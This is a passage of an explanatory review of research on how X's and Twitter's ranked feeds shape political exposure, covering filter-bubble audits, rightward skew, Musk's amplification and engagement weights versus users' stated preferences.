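Each link's score is the reader's ideology, from −3 (extremely liberal) to +3 (extremely conservative), multiplied by the outlet's slant, from −42 to +42 on Ad Fontes Media's scale. The New York Times has a slant of −8.13, so a Times link scores 24.39 for an extremely liberal reader (−3 × −8.13) and −8.13 for a slightly conservative one. The average score was 2.82 lower in the For You week. For a reader at either end of the ideology scale, a drop of that size would mean seeing outlets that were, on average, 0.94 points closer to the other side (2.82 / 3) on the 84-point slant scale.

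The score can fall without people seeing more of the other side. If an extremely liberal reader goes from outlets at −12 to outlets at −8, her score falls from 36 to 24 even if she sees no conservative outlets. This probably explains part of the result, because the outlets in the For You week were also less extreme. During the week of ordinary use, left-leaning people got 2.7% of the news links in their For You timelines from right-leaning outlets, compared with 1.5% in their Following timelines. Right-leaning people got 11.8% from left-leaning outlets in For You, compared with 13.5% in Following.

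News links also made up only 3.26% of the posts these people saw in the Following week and 0.94% in the For You week. The experiment is good evidence that X's ranking did not favour more partisan news outlets in late 2023. It cannot show what happened to the other posts, which would include most of what politicians, commentators and ordinary users write about politics. Wang and colleagues also counted every post that people loaded on X in a desktop browser. In the first week, two thirds of those posts came from profiles, searches and other pages outside the two timelines.

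### 120 accounts in the 2024 election

Ye and colleagues studied the people whose posts X adds to a feed even though the user doesn't follow them, which a count of news links leaves out. They ran four groups of thirty accounts, which followed the left, the right, both or nobody, and saved 9.79 million posts from For You timelines in October and November 2024.

Accounts that the puppets did not follow supplied 59% of posts in left-leaning feeds, 56% in right-leaning feeds and 62% in balanced ones. Ye and colleagues say that X's use of such posts has grown since 2023, when the share was 37%. But the 2023 figure comes from the French volunteers, who followed 682 accounts on average, whereas each partisan puppet followed 14. In 2020, such posts already made up 55% of the eight puppets' Twitter timelines. The share may depend as much on how many posts the accounts a person follows produce as on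 the year.

For each group, the researchers took the 50 accounts that X recommended most and compared how often they appeared in the feeds of partisan and balanced puppets, giving more weight to posts near the top. Left-leaning feeds mostly showed more of left-leaning accounts and less of right-leaning ones than balanced feeds did, and right-leaning feeds mostly showed the reverse. The accounts that X amplified gained an average of 36.76% in weighted exposure in left-leaning feeds and 30.29% in right-leaning feeds. A few gained more than 50%.

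These percentages apply to individual accounts, not whole feeds. Suppose a liberal commentator has a weighted count of 4 appearances per 1,000 posts in balanced feeds. The researchers' formula adds 1 to both counts before comparing them, so an amplification of 36.76% means about 5.8 appearances in left-leaning feeds (5 × 1.3676 − 1). A left-leaning user would see the commentator slightly more often, but the user's feed would not be 37% more Democratic.

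The biggest gains in left-leaning feeds went to Ron Filipkowski, a former prosecutor who criticises conservatives, to the commentary account Mueller, She Wrote, and to the actor George Takei. Musk, the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and the right-wing media personality Jack Posobiec lost the most. In right-leaning feeds, the satirical influencer catturd2 gained the most and the liberal influencer JoJoFromJerz lost the most. Earlier audits had focused on news outlets and elected politicians, but many of the accounts X promoted here were neither.

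Musk, Kirk and Posobiec were still among the 50 accounts that X recommended most to left-leaning puppets, but they appeared less often than in balanced feeds. X reduced exposure to opposing accounts about as much on the left as on the right. Like-minded accounts gained slightly more on the left, and the difference was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that X builds stronger bubbles for Democrats. An account that already appears often in balanced feeds needs more extra posts for the same percentage gain, so the two averages also depend on how often each side's like-minded accounts appeared in balanced feeds.

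### Accounts that followed nobody

Thirty puppets followed no one, so X could not infer their politics from follows. The researchers added up the weighted exposure of the accounts that X recommended most to these puppets and calculated each side's share.

| Accounts counted | Right-leaning | Left-leaning | Right relative to left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 30.16% | 12.92% | 2.3 times |
| Top 50 | 35.26% | 22.34% | 1.6 times |
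| Top 100 | 31.39% | 20.83% | 1.5 times |

The rest went to accounts the researchers did not place on either side. The gap shrinks as the count includes more accounts, so the figure for the top 20 overstates the lean of the wider feed.

This is evidence that the feed leans one way for everyone, not that it creates a filter bubble, because X had no political behaviour to respond to. The evidence has the same base-rate problem as the counts of outlets on Google News, because Ye and colleagues did not measure how many eligible posts came from each side. If right-leaning accounts were posting more, or drawing more reactions, in the weeks around Donald Trump's victory, a system that promotes popular posts would have favoured them regardless of their politics.

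New accounts started with a right-leaning feed, but following just 14 left-leaning sources was enough for puppets to receive recommendations mainly from the left. Ye and colleagues infer that a new user's feed "quickly" fills with like-minded voices, but their averages cover the whole audit and do not show how long the change took.

### Would real users get the same feeds?

The puppets followed only news and politics so that other interests would not obscure the effect of politics. Few people use the site that way. Milli and colleagues (2023) found in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that about 30% of their participants' timelines contained no political posts. X would probably add fewer partisan commentators to the feed of a real user who also had other interests.

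The puppet accounts never reacted to posts, so the result could also overstate or understate how much of their own side active partisans see on X. Liking posts from their own side would have given X a stronger signal of their politics and might have led it to show them more of the same, while arguing with the other side might have brought them more posts from that side. The figures describe what X shows a new partisan account that doesn't react to posts.

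### How much comes from the accounts people follow?

Comparing partisan and balanced puppets shows that X's feed responds to which accounts a user follows, but not whether the ranked feed is more partisan than those accounts. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026) tested the latter in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, using data from 2 to 25 November 2022, around the US midterm elections and just after Musk bought Twitter.

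The researchers started 20 accounts, each following one Democratic or Republican candidate in one of five close Senate races. Twice a day, half of the accounts followed six more people, picked at random from those their existing follows had retweeted, and the other half followed six from Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions. By November the researchers could use 18 accounts, five whose follows leaned left, five whose follows leaned right and eight in between. A program saved the first fifty posts of both timelines twice a day, 90,544 posts in all.

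The researchers scored each post's author from −1, for people who mostly retweeted left-leaning influencers, to +1, for those who mostly retweeted right-leaning ones. Switching from the chronological to the ranked timeline moved the average score 0.12 to the right. Following right-leaning instead of left-leaning accounts moved it 1.54, almost thirteen times as far.

The ratio needs careful interpretation because its two numbers measure different things. The two groups' follows were 1.37 points apart on a scale only 2 points long, so 1.54 is roughly the distance between a committed Democrat's feed and a committed Republican's. The smaller number is the difference between two timelines that one person can switch between. Even so, 1.54 is so much larger than the other number that ranking can have created only a small part of the difference between the two sides' feeds.

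The direction of the shift also fits poorly with the filter bubble hypothesis. Ranking moved left-leaning accounts' feeds right, towards the centre, when showing each side its own views would have moved them left. This may be because ranking reduced election posts in their feeds from 31% to 25%, and authors who stay out of politics score zero. Their chronological feeds had also been further left than the average account they followed, so ranking partly corrected an existing tilt. The feeds of neutral and right-leaning accounts also moved right, which took them further from the centre. Right-leaning users could have experienced this as a narrowing of views, but either personalisation or a general shift to the right could have caused it.

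Duskin and colleagues conclude that their results rebut the filter bubble and that users' preferences are the main influence on what they see. The first conclusion is reasonable for Twitter in November 2022, at least for accounts that don't react to posts. The second goes beyond the experiment, because the accounts had no preferences. A program chose whom they followed, and for half the accounts it chose from Twitter's own suggestions. Software can therefore influence a feed through the follow list as well as the ranking. Here it probably didn't narrow the feeds, since the team's earlier analysis of the same election found that networks grown from Twitter's suggestions were more politically mixed than those grown from retweets.

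### Why do the audits disagree?

| Audit | Whose feeds, and when | Compared with | What the researchers scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandy and Diakopoulos | 8 puppets, 2020 | Chronological timeline | Accounts and news sites | A smaller share of posts from accounts common to both sides, little change in news sites |
| Duskin and colleagues | 18 puppets, 2022 | Chronological timeline | Authors' politics | A small shift to the right in every group |
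| Bouchaud and colleagues | 463 volunteers, 2023 | Everything that followed accounts posted | Followed accounts | More of their own side for the left, less for the centre-right |
| Wang and colleagues | 243 volunteers, 2023 | Chronological timeline | Outlets in news links | Less like-minded and less extreme |
| Ye and colleagues | 120 puppets, 2024 | Balanced puppets | Accounts not followed | More of their own side |

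Whether X appears to show people more of their own side can depend on the baseline. Suppose 95% of the political posts from accounts Maria follows favour Democrats. X adds posts from accounts she does not follow, and 80% of the political ones favour Democrats. For someone who follows both parties, 50% of the added political posts do. X is adding more posts from Maria's side than it would for that person, but it is also making her feed more mixed than if she saw only the accounts she follows.

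Something like this probably happened in 2024. The left-leaning puppets followed only Democrats and left-leaning outlets, so a chronological timeline would have shown them hardly anything from the right except what those accounts reposted. Their For You timelines still included Musk and Kirk. Ye and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of timeline, but the partisan puppets' For You timelines may well have been broader than chronological ones. The chronological baseline is more relevant to Pariser's worry about what software hides from people, while the balanced baseline is better for showing that Maria and Tom receive different recommendations because of their politics.

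X can also have opposite effects on posts from accounts a user follows and posts from other accounts, as it did for the left-wing French volunteers. If it narrows the range of views in one group and widens it in the other, a study that scores the whole timeline may find little change.

The audits also scored different things. In 2020, Twitter's ranking showed the eight puppets a smaller share of posts from accounts common to both sides, but it left the political mix of news sites almost unchanged. The milder news outlets of 2023 and the partisan commentators of 2024 are therefore compatible findings, since a feed can contain both, especially when ranking removes most links. In the midterm audit, 21% of chronological posts linked to another website, compared with under 4% of ranked ones, so a score based on links covers only a small and unusual part of a ranked feed.

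The difference between puppet accounts and real users does not fully explain the remaining disagreement, because the puppet audits' results conflict with one another, and so do those of the two audits that used volunteers. Activity may still matter a great deal, since real users give the ranking model a history of reactions to learn from. These studies cannot show how much it matters, because none of them compared active and passive accounts that had the same follows.

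Ye and colleagues suggest that X's algorithm moved away from promoting moderate content and towards reinforcing what users already prefer. That is possible, but their audit also differs from the 2023 ones in its baseline, its accounts and the posts it scored, and any of these differences could explain the different result.

All five audits also predate X's January 2026 model, which relies on a user's past reactions, so a puppet account that never reacts to posts gives it almost no data. To audit the present feed, researchers would need accounts that react to posts in controlled ways. They would also need to compare each account's For You timeline with its Following timeline and with the feeds of accounts that follow both parties.

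## Does X favour the right for everyone?

In 2024, even X accounts that followed nobody received more posts from the right than from the left. In a field experiment, conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Twitter's researchers measured a similar lean in 2020, two years before Elon Musk bought the company, although many people attribute the lean to him.

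### The users Twitter left on the old timeline

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the chronological timeline. Another random 4% got the ranked timeline and served as the comparison group. Twitter assigned new accounts the same way when they joined, and each account stayed in its group.

Twitter had created the groups to monitor its product. For *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár and colleagues used them to track posts from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between 1 April and 15 August 2020. They counted a person as reached if at least half of a post stayed on the screen for half a second. For each day, they then calculated:

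amplification = ((people reached in the ranked group + 1) / (4 × people reached in the chronological group + 4) − 1) × 100%

The fours account for the ranked group being four times as large as the chronological group. If a party's posts reached 1,000 people in the chronological group and 8,000 in the ranked group, its amplification would be almost exactly 100%. Someone with the ranked timeline would then be twice as likely to see at least one of its posts.

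Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, but it usually helped the right more. The researchers compared the largest mainstream parties of the left and right in each country, and the right gained significantly more in the United States, Japan, Britain, France, Spain and Canada. Germany was the only country where the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Liberals gained 43% and the Conservatives 167%. In Britain, Labour gained 112% and the Conservatives 176%.

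Being in power does not explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed in Britain but were in opposition in Canada. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country, so Twitter did not simply promote extremes.

When the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, however, party made no significant difference. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each person once, however many of its politicians that person sees. Suppose two conservatives each reach 100 people on the chronological timeline and 200 on the ranked one, with no overlap between their audiences. Each politician's reach doubles, and so does their party's, from 200 to 400. Two liberals have the same individual figures, but 100 people see both of them on the ranked timeline, so their party's reach grows by only 50%, from 200 to 300. Ranking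 may therefore have spread the right's posts across more people without favouring the typical right-wing politician.

Twitter's rightward lean was smaller for American news and depended on who had rated the outlets. By AllSides' ratings, Twitter amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-wing outlets marginally more than left-wing ones. By Ad Fontes Media's ratings, the most left-wing outlets gained relatively little (10.5%), and the other groups differed less from one another.

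Ranking probably had a larger effect than these figures show. People with the chronological timeline still saw posts that others had found on a ranked timeline and reposted, which made the two groups more alike.

Huszár and colleagues could not explain why the right gained more, though they suggested that parties may use Twitter differently. Twitter said when it released the study that it had identified what was happening, but that the reason was much harder to establish. The company considered amplification a problem if it came from preferential treatment in the algorithm's design rather than from how people interacted with the algorithm. The argument about X has centred on that distinction ever since.

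### A jump in July 2024

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and Musk endorsed him shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) used a statistical test to find when the attention Musk's posts received that year moved away from its earlier average, and found that this happened on the day of the endorsement. Views of his posts then rose by 138%, compared with 57% for a set of other prominent political accounts that included Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson. Reposts of his posts rose by 238%, compared with 152% for the other accounts, and likes rose by 186%, compared with 130%.

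The researchers also compared five popular accounts from each party, using 56,184 posts. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reported that the Republican accounts already had more views than the Democratic ones before July and gained more afterwards. But reposts did not differ significantly between the parties before or after.

The news could explain the timing just as well as a change to the algorithm could, because an assassination attempt would send people to X either way. Comparing Musk with other accounts removes that general surge only if the events raised interest in everyone equally, and interest in Musk may have risen more because he had just become one of Trump's most famous supporters. View counts also don't show whether people found a post in their For You timeline, on Musk's profile or through a link. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the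 paper for Iyer's article, said it was hard to tell whether the pattern was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm".

### The German election of 2025

*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Prama, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) audited X's feeds using two sock-puppet accounts that followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. From 3 to 31 January 2025, a program saved the first 35 posts in each account's feeds every half hour. The researchers also collected the posts of 436 German politicians and compared each party's share of those posts with its share of the politicians' appearances in the For You timeline. The table gives the results for five of the parties and how many of each party's accounts the puppets followed.

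| Party | Share of politicians' posts | Share of politicians' appearances | Appearances relative to posts | Accounts followed, of those studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% | 2.5 times | 8 of 67 |
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% | 7.6 times | 7 of 13 |
| CDU (centre right) | 13.5% | 9.9% | 0.7 times | 9 of 72 |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% | 0.2 times | 8 of 89 |
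| SPD (centre left) | 12.5% | 1% | 0.1 times | 9 of 71 |

Prama and colleagues conclude that X over-represented both ends of the political spectrum, not only the right. The evidence that it over-represented the BSW is weaker than it appears, because the puppets followed more than half of the BSW accounts in the study but only about one in eight of the AfD's or the CDU's, and X is more likely to show posts from followed accounts. The BSW made up 10.9% of the accounts the puppets followed, almost the same as its share of appearances. The comparison between the AfD, the CDU and the SPD does not have this problem, so the AfD's lead is the more solid finding.

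The AfD's posts also drew more likes and reposts than other parties' posts. To test whether this popularity explained the lead, the researchers modelled how often each post appeared, using its views and reactions and whether the puppets followed its author. AfD posts still appeared about one more time each than these factors predicted, and BSW posts about four more times. But a simple preference for extremes does not fit the results, because the CSU, the CDU's mainstream conservative sister party in Bavaria, had a slightly larger unexplained advantage than the AfD. The model explained only 7% of the variation in how often posts appeared, or 6% when party was left out. It did not include most of what determined a post's success, such as its text and pictures.

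The two puppets had nearly identical feeds, so the audit in effect covers one kind of user, who follows politicians of every party and nobody else. The accounts that appeared most often belonged to Musk, the American far-right broadcaster Alex Jones, and two AfD politicians.

### Is somebody tipping the scale?

The simplest explanation for a right-wing lean is that Musk wants one, but nobody has published direct evidence that X's engineers have boosted a party. There is a precedent for Musk interfering to promote his own account, though that is different from promoting a party. According to Graham and Andrejevic, he reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts in February 2023, after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl did better than his.

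A lean could also arise without any such decision, since conservatives may be more active on X than they used to be. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) reviewed surveys in which American users went from mostly Democratic before Musk's takeover to about evenly split by the 2024 election. Left-leaning users posted 45% more often than right-leaning ones in 2020 and 5% less often in 2024. Fox News reported a count by Quorum in which the ten most active congressional accounts on X in 2024 were all Republican, up from six a year earlier. A Washington Post analysis, reposted by Reader Supported News as *On Elon Musk's X, Republicans Go Viral as Democrats Disappear*, raised the possibility that left-wing users had shifted the balance by leaving.

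Such activity explains why X might contain more right-wing posts, but not why ranking would add to the lean. A party that posts twice as much will also fill more of the chronological timeline, so Twitter's 2020 comparison largely accounts for it. The German audit also accounted for it, by comparing how often posts appeared with how many were published. For ranking to favour the right, the model has to predict more reactions to each right-wing post. Conservatives' followers may be quicker to like and reply, or conservatives may write more provocatively.

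Musk's attention could have a similar effect. He began publicly supporting the AfD on 20 December 2024, and people reacted to the party's posts about twice as much in January as they had between mid-November and mid-December. If his followers liked those posts because he had recommended the party, the ranking model would have treated them as popular, even if it had no rule about German politics.

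Efstratiou and colleagues compared several of these explanations using real people's ranked and chronological timelines from 11 to 27 February 2023. They classed accounts as left-leaning or right-leaning by which participants followed them. The table shows how much more or less often these accounts appeared in the ranked timeline than expected from the accounts each group followed.

| Participants | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
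|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −14% | +105% |
| Independents | −20% | +31% |
| Republicans | −28% | +13% |

The ranked timeline shifted what everyone saw to the right, whereas a filter bubble would have shown Democrats more from the left. The 105% increase in right-leaning accounts for Democrats was from a small base. These accounts made up about 14% of what Democrats saw, compared with about 7% expected from the accounts they followed.

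Factors other than politics also seem to have affected which accounts gained and lost most in the ranked timelines. Musk's account appeared in the chronological timelines of 94 of the 376 people in the politically balanced sample and in the ranked timelines of 179. Several of the other accounts that gained most belonged to provocative influencers, while the satirical site The Onion, the Associated Press and the New York Times lost the most.

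To separate the effect of an account's politics from that of its behaviour, the researchers modelled 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. The strongest predictor of a gain in viewers was whether Musk had replied to or reposted the account since buying Twitter. These accounts gained about 1.5 more viewers among the 376 participants than similar accounts he had ignored. Accounts also gained viewers if they posted more agitating content, defined as posts that stir up controversy or conflict, and lost viewers if they posted more about politics, while paying for a checkmark made no difference.

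Right-leaning accounts had more of both advantages. On average, 30% of their posts were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts, and Musk had interacted with 17% of right-leaning accounts and 4% of left-leaning ones. In a model that controlled for these differences, a right-wing lean no longer predicted any gain.

Posting style and Musk's attention therefore explain the right's gains better than political leaning does, but they don't explain the whole gap between the sides. In the same model, left-leaning accounts still lost viewers compared with neutral ones. The model also left about three quarters of the variation unexplained. Agitating posts were identified using a language model, which was only moderately accurate on the 200 posts that one researcher checked.

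Cause and effect are also uncertain. Musk may have replied to accounts because the ranked timeline was already showing them to him and everyone else. The surge in Musk's own reach may partly reflect the engineers' reported work, since the Super Bowl took place on 12 February 2023, the second day of data collection.

If X shows Musk's posts to nearly everyone and he mostly replies to conservatives, the feed will lean right even if its code ignores party. Whether that counts as X favouring the right depends on why his posts are so prominent. The lean is a by-product of his popularity if that alone explains his reach, but if engineers raised his reach, they also raised the reach of the people he promotes, whether or not they meant to.

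The published code does not show whether X favours the right on purpose. The 2023 version could identify Musk's posts and Democratic and Republican users, although Efstratiou and colleagues think these labels were for testing and monitoring. Bekavac and Mayer found no ranking step in the 2025 code that used a post's political label, but X can change settings that it has not published. Stray guesses that Musk is not skewing the ranking and that right-wing users are simply more engaged, but acknowledges that outsiders can't know. The feed's rightward lean in 2020 gives his guess some support, since it shows that ranking can favour the right under an owner with no interest in doing so.

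### The claim that X favours Democrats

The Media Research Center, a conservative group, argues that X leans left. In July 2024 the group gave Democratic senators an average "visibility score" of 82.4 out of 100 and Republican senators 66.8, according to the Washington Examiner's *X boosts radicals on the Left and considers Schumer ‘King of Congress’* (2024). In the House, Democrats averaged 67 and Republicans 58.6. *Can’t Blame Jack Dorsey This Time* (Schneider, 2025) repeated the charge.

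The scores do not come from anybody's feed. As NewsBusters' *Exposed X Algorithm Propping Up Harris Amid Trump VP Announcement* (2024) explains, the group's staff asked the chatbot Grok to rate each politician from 0 to 100 on four qualities. They then asked Grok eight times how much each quality counted and averaged its answers, which varied slightly. The published figures for Kamala Harris fit this formula:

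visibility = 0.38 × mass appeal + 0.30 × reputation + 0.21 × (100 − toxicity) + 0.11 × follower retention

Harris had 85 for mass appeal, 72 for reputation, 25 for toxicity and 90 for follower retention, so her score is 32.3 + 21.6 + 15.75 + 9.9 = 79.55, almost exactly the 79.53 that the group reported. But Grok supplied every number, and the group offers no evidence that it had access to the values X uses. A chatbot will produce a plausible score for a senator's reputation with or without that access. Twitter did have an internal reputation score for accounts, called Tweepcred, so the idea of a hidden rating is not far-fetched. The group could have tested it by checking whether politicians with high scores reach more people, but did not.

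Its later work gives another reason for doubt. The Media Research Center (2025) used the same method on news outlets and got average reputation scores of 83 for the left and 72 for the right. It also asked Grok about Trump, Musk and two government officials, and concluded that the chatbot relied heavily on left-wing sources. If so, Grok would probably rate liberal politicians and newspapers as more reputable whatever X's feed did with their posts. The group treats a score of 65 as the threshold for suppression, and the share of right-leaning outlets below it fell from 75% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. The group credited X with much less censorship, but Grok may have answered differently for other reasons.

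Twitter's 2020 experiment compared what people saw in feeds with and without ranking, and showed that Republicans in Congress gained more from ranking than Democrats did. That result is old, but the visibility scores are no reason to think that Democrats now gain more.

### A similar lean on TikTok

TikTok, which Musk doesn't own, also leaned right, according to *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), so Musk may not be the main reason for X's lean. In 323 experiments in New York, Texas and Georgia, sock-puppet accounts watched Democratic or Republican videos and then received more than 280,000 recommendations. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the other side, most of it attacking Democrats. Differences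 in likes, comments, shares and follower counts did not explain the gap.

However, the two sets of training videos were not perfectly matched. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* acknowledges that the Republican videos came more often from independent creators and the Democratic ones more often from officeholders. It does not claim that TikTok intended the lean, which may have come from the algorithm's design, the videos people were making that year, or both.

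## Why does X show people posts they oppose?

In 2024 X put posts by Elon Musk and Charlie Kirk in the feeds of test accounts that followed only Democrats and left-leaning news outlets. X's model estimates whether a user will react to a post, not whether they agree with it, and an angry reply counts as a reaction. Posts that please a user and posts that infuriate them can therefore both rise in their feed, while posts they read without reacting gain little.

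### What an angry reply is worth

Suppose two posts from accounts Maria does not follow compete for a place in her For You timeline. One is a Democratic senator's post about hospital funding, which she might like but has no reason to reply to. The other is a Republican commentator's attack on her governor, which she would rarely like but might well reply to in order to argue. The table uses invented probabilities and counts only likes and replies.

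| | Senator's post | Commentator's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Predicted probability of a reply | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Score if likes and replies both have a weight of 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.015 |
| Score with the August 2026 weights (like 0.5, reply 5) | 0.060 | 0.105 |
| Score with the 2023 weights (like 0.5, reply 13.5) | 0.077 | 0.275 |

If replies and likes have equal weight, the senator's post easily outranks the attack. The attack ranks higher once a reply has more than five times the weight of a like. In August 2026 a reply had ten times the weight of a like, and *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a weight 27 times as large in the 2023 code.

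Maria can also push the attack down her feed. The weight on "not interested" was −43.2 in August, so the attack would fall below the senator's post if the model put the chance of her pressing that button at slightly more than one in a thousand. People who argue with opposing posts should therefore see them more often than people who dismiss them.

Replies, like reports, are rarer than likes and need a larger weight to count, so the large weight on replies does not mean that X set out to reward arguments. Some of the weight helps friends more than opponents. When two people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August release. By early December X had also written a 70% cut for strangers' posts that attract unusually many reposts or link clicks for their number of likes. X calls this signal "negativity",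 but Mick found the cut switched off.

### What ranking added, and how readers felt

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking favoured provocative posts and whether readers wanted them. In February 2023, they recorded the ranked and chronological timelines of 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and 56% were Democrats.

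A browser extension copied the first ten posts from each person's ranked timeline, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw these posts in random order and answered questions about each one. For each political post, they said which side it favoured, whether its author was hostile to political opponents, and whether the post made them feel better or worse about each side.

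| Share of political posts that | Chronological timeline | Ranked timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Favoured the reader's side | 48% | 50% |
| Favoured the other side | 11% | 16% |
| Were moderate (the remainder) | 41% | 34% |

Ranking raised the share of opposing posts by five percentage points and the share of posts from the reader's own side by two, while the share of moderate posts fell. Posts from the reader's own side outnumbered opposing ones by about three to one in the ranked timeline, compared with more than four to one in the chronological timeline. If Twitter had been building a filter bubble out of the accounts people followed, the share of opposing posts should have fallen.

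Readers might see hostility in anything an opponent writes, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts. Its labels showed the same overall pattern.

People felt worse about the other side after reading posts from the ranked timeline than after reading chronological ones, by 0.17 standard deviations. This effect is small. If answers follow a bell curve, it would move a typical answer from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. People also felt slightly better about their own side (0.08), though this change was not statistically significant among left-leaning readers. Political posts from the ranked timeline made readers angrier, by 0.37 standard deviations. People gave all of these answers straight after reading a post, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that such reactions may not last.

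### Is a reaction a preference?

For each post, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the ranked timeline's posts slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political posts lower than the chronological timeline's (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their posts. On political posts, then, what people said they wanted (their stated preferences) differed from what they chose in practice (their revealed preferences).

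*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that compared recommendations matching what people actually wanted at the moment with recommendations matching what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was better spent with the second kind and were more willing to use that service again. This weakens the argument that engagement ranking is right to rely on behaviour because people may tell researchers they want calm, informative posts just to sound respectable.

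Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly twenty posts a person had rated as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. The posts in this timeline were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's ranked timeline.

Nearly all of the improvement came from removing posts by the other side, and with them the attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before. A service that showed people the posts they say they want might therefore come closer to Pariser's filter bubble than one that tries to maximise reactions. The new timeline also did no measurably better than Twitter's at improving how readers felt about either side.

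That trade-off may be avoidable. The simulation chose from only twenty posts per person, half of them selected by Twitter's engagement ranking, so it may have had few civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, they greatly reduced the hostility to opponents in the simulated feeds without showing people more of their own side.

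Whether people say they want opposing views may also depend on how researchers ask. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to assemble a news feed for a fictional person. The participants had engaged with unreliable posts despite saying they wanted reliable ones, but in this task they prioritised accuracy and diversity. The study cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people whose words and behaviour matched. It suggests that someone may reject an opponent's post when judging it alone but still want opposing views in a feed as a whole.

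### Posts that clash with people's values

The 2023 study asked people about individual posts, while *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) asked what they care about in life. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and recorded each person's For You and Following feeds. They measured how people prioritised 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the same values in the posts.

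The researchers estimated how much each value expressed in a post from a followed account raised or lowered the post's chance of promotion into the For You feed. Of Schwartz's four broad groups of values, "conservation" (security, tradition and obeying rules) raised the chance most, with a coefficient of 0.133, and "self-transcendence" (caring for others and protecting nature) lowered it most, with a coefficient of −0.054.

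They then compared the order of each person's values with the order in which X promoted them. Suppose there were only three values, and Maria ranked caring first, nature second and tradition third. The rank correlation would be +1 if X promoted them in the same order and −1 if X promoted them in reverse order.

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (a correlation of 0.302), with no difference between the parties. The values that X promoted had a slight negative correlation with people's own, averaging −0.150. Given any two values, X would favour the one a person cared about more about 45% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The table gives the correlations by party.

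| Compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X promoted, in a replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values people thought X promoted | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The mismatch for Democrats appeared in both studies. For Republicans the correlation was close to zero in both and changed sign between them, so it is safer to describe X's ranking as roughly neutral towards their values than as clashing with them. *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers' article for general readers in Fast Company Middle East, describes the mismatch as more than four times greater for Democrats, but that ratio means little because the Republican correlation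 could as easily be positive.

A post can conflict with a user's values without supporting the other party. The study labelled posts by the values they appeal to, not by whom they support, and it covered only posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. For example, a Democratic politician who demands that a president obey the courts is appealing to respect for rules. If a user ranks that value low, the post would count as a mismatch even if the user agrees with it. The study is therefore better evidence that ranking by engagement shows people posts that don't match their values than that it shows them the other party's posts.

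Some of the same researchers built an alternative, described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026). People set how much they wanted each value to count, and a program reordered their own X feeds to match. Across 188 reordered feeds, the new order had almost no relationship to X's (an average correlation of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1). In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein warned that such feeds could merely echo personal tastes, the same risk that appeared in the 2023 simulation.

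### Do replies explain the mismatch?

Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend them, X's model learns from the replies, and the feed then shows them more similar posts. Likes and reposts cannot start such a loop, because both parties mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. Most engagement therefore contradicts Stanford HAI's summary that people engage more with content they disagree with. The explanation depends on replies, which made up only 6.8% of reactions.

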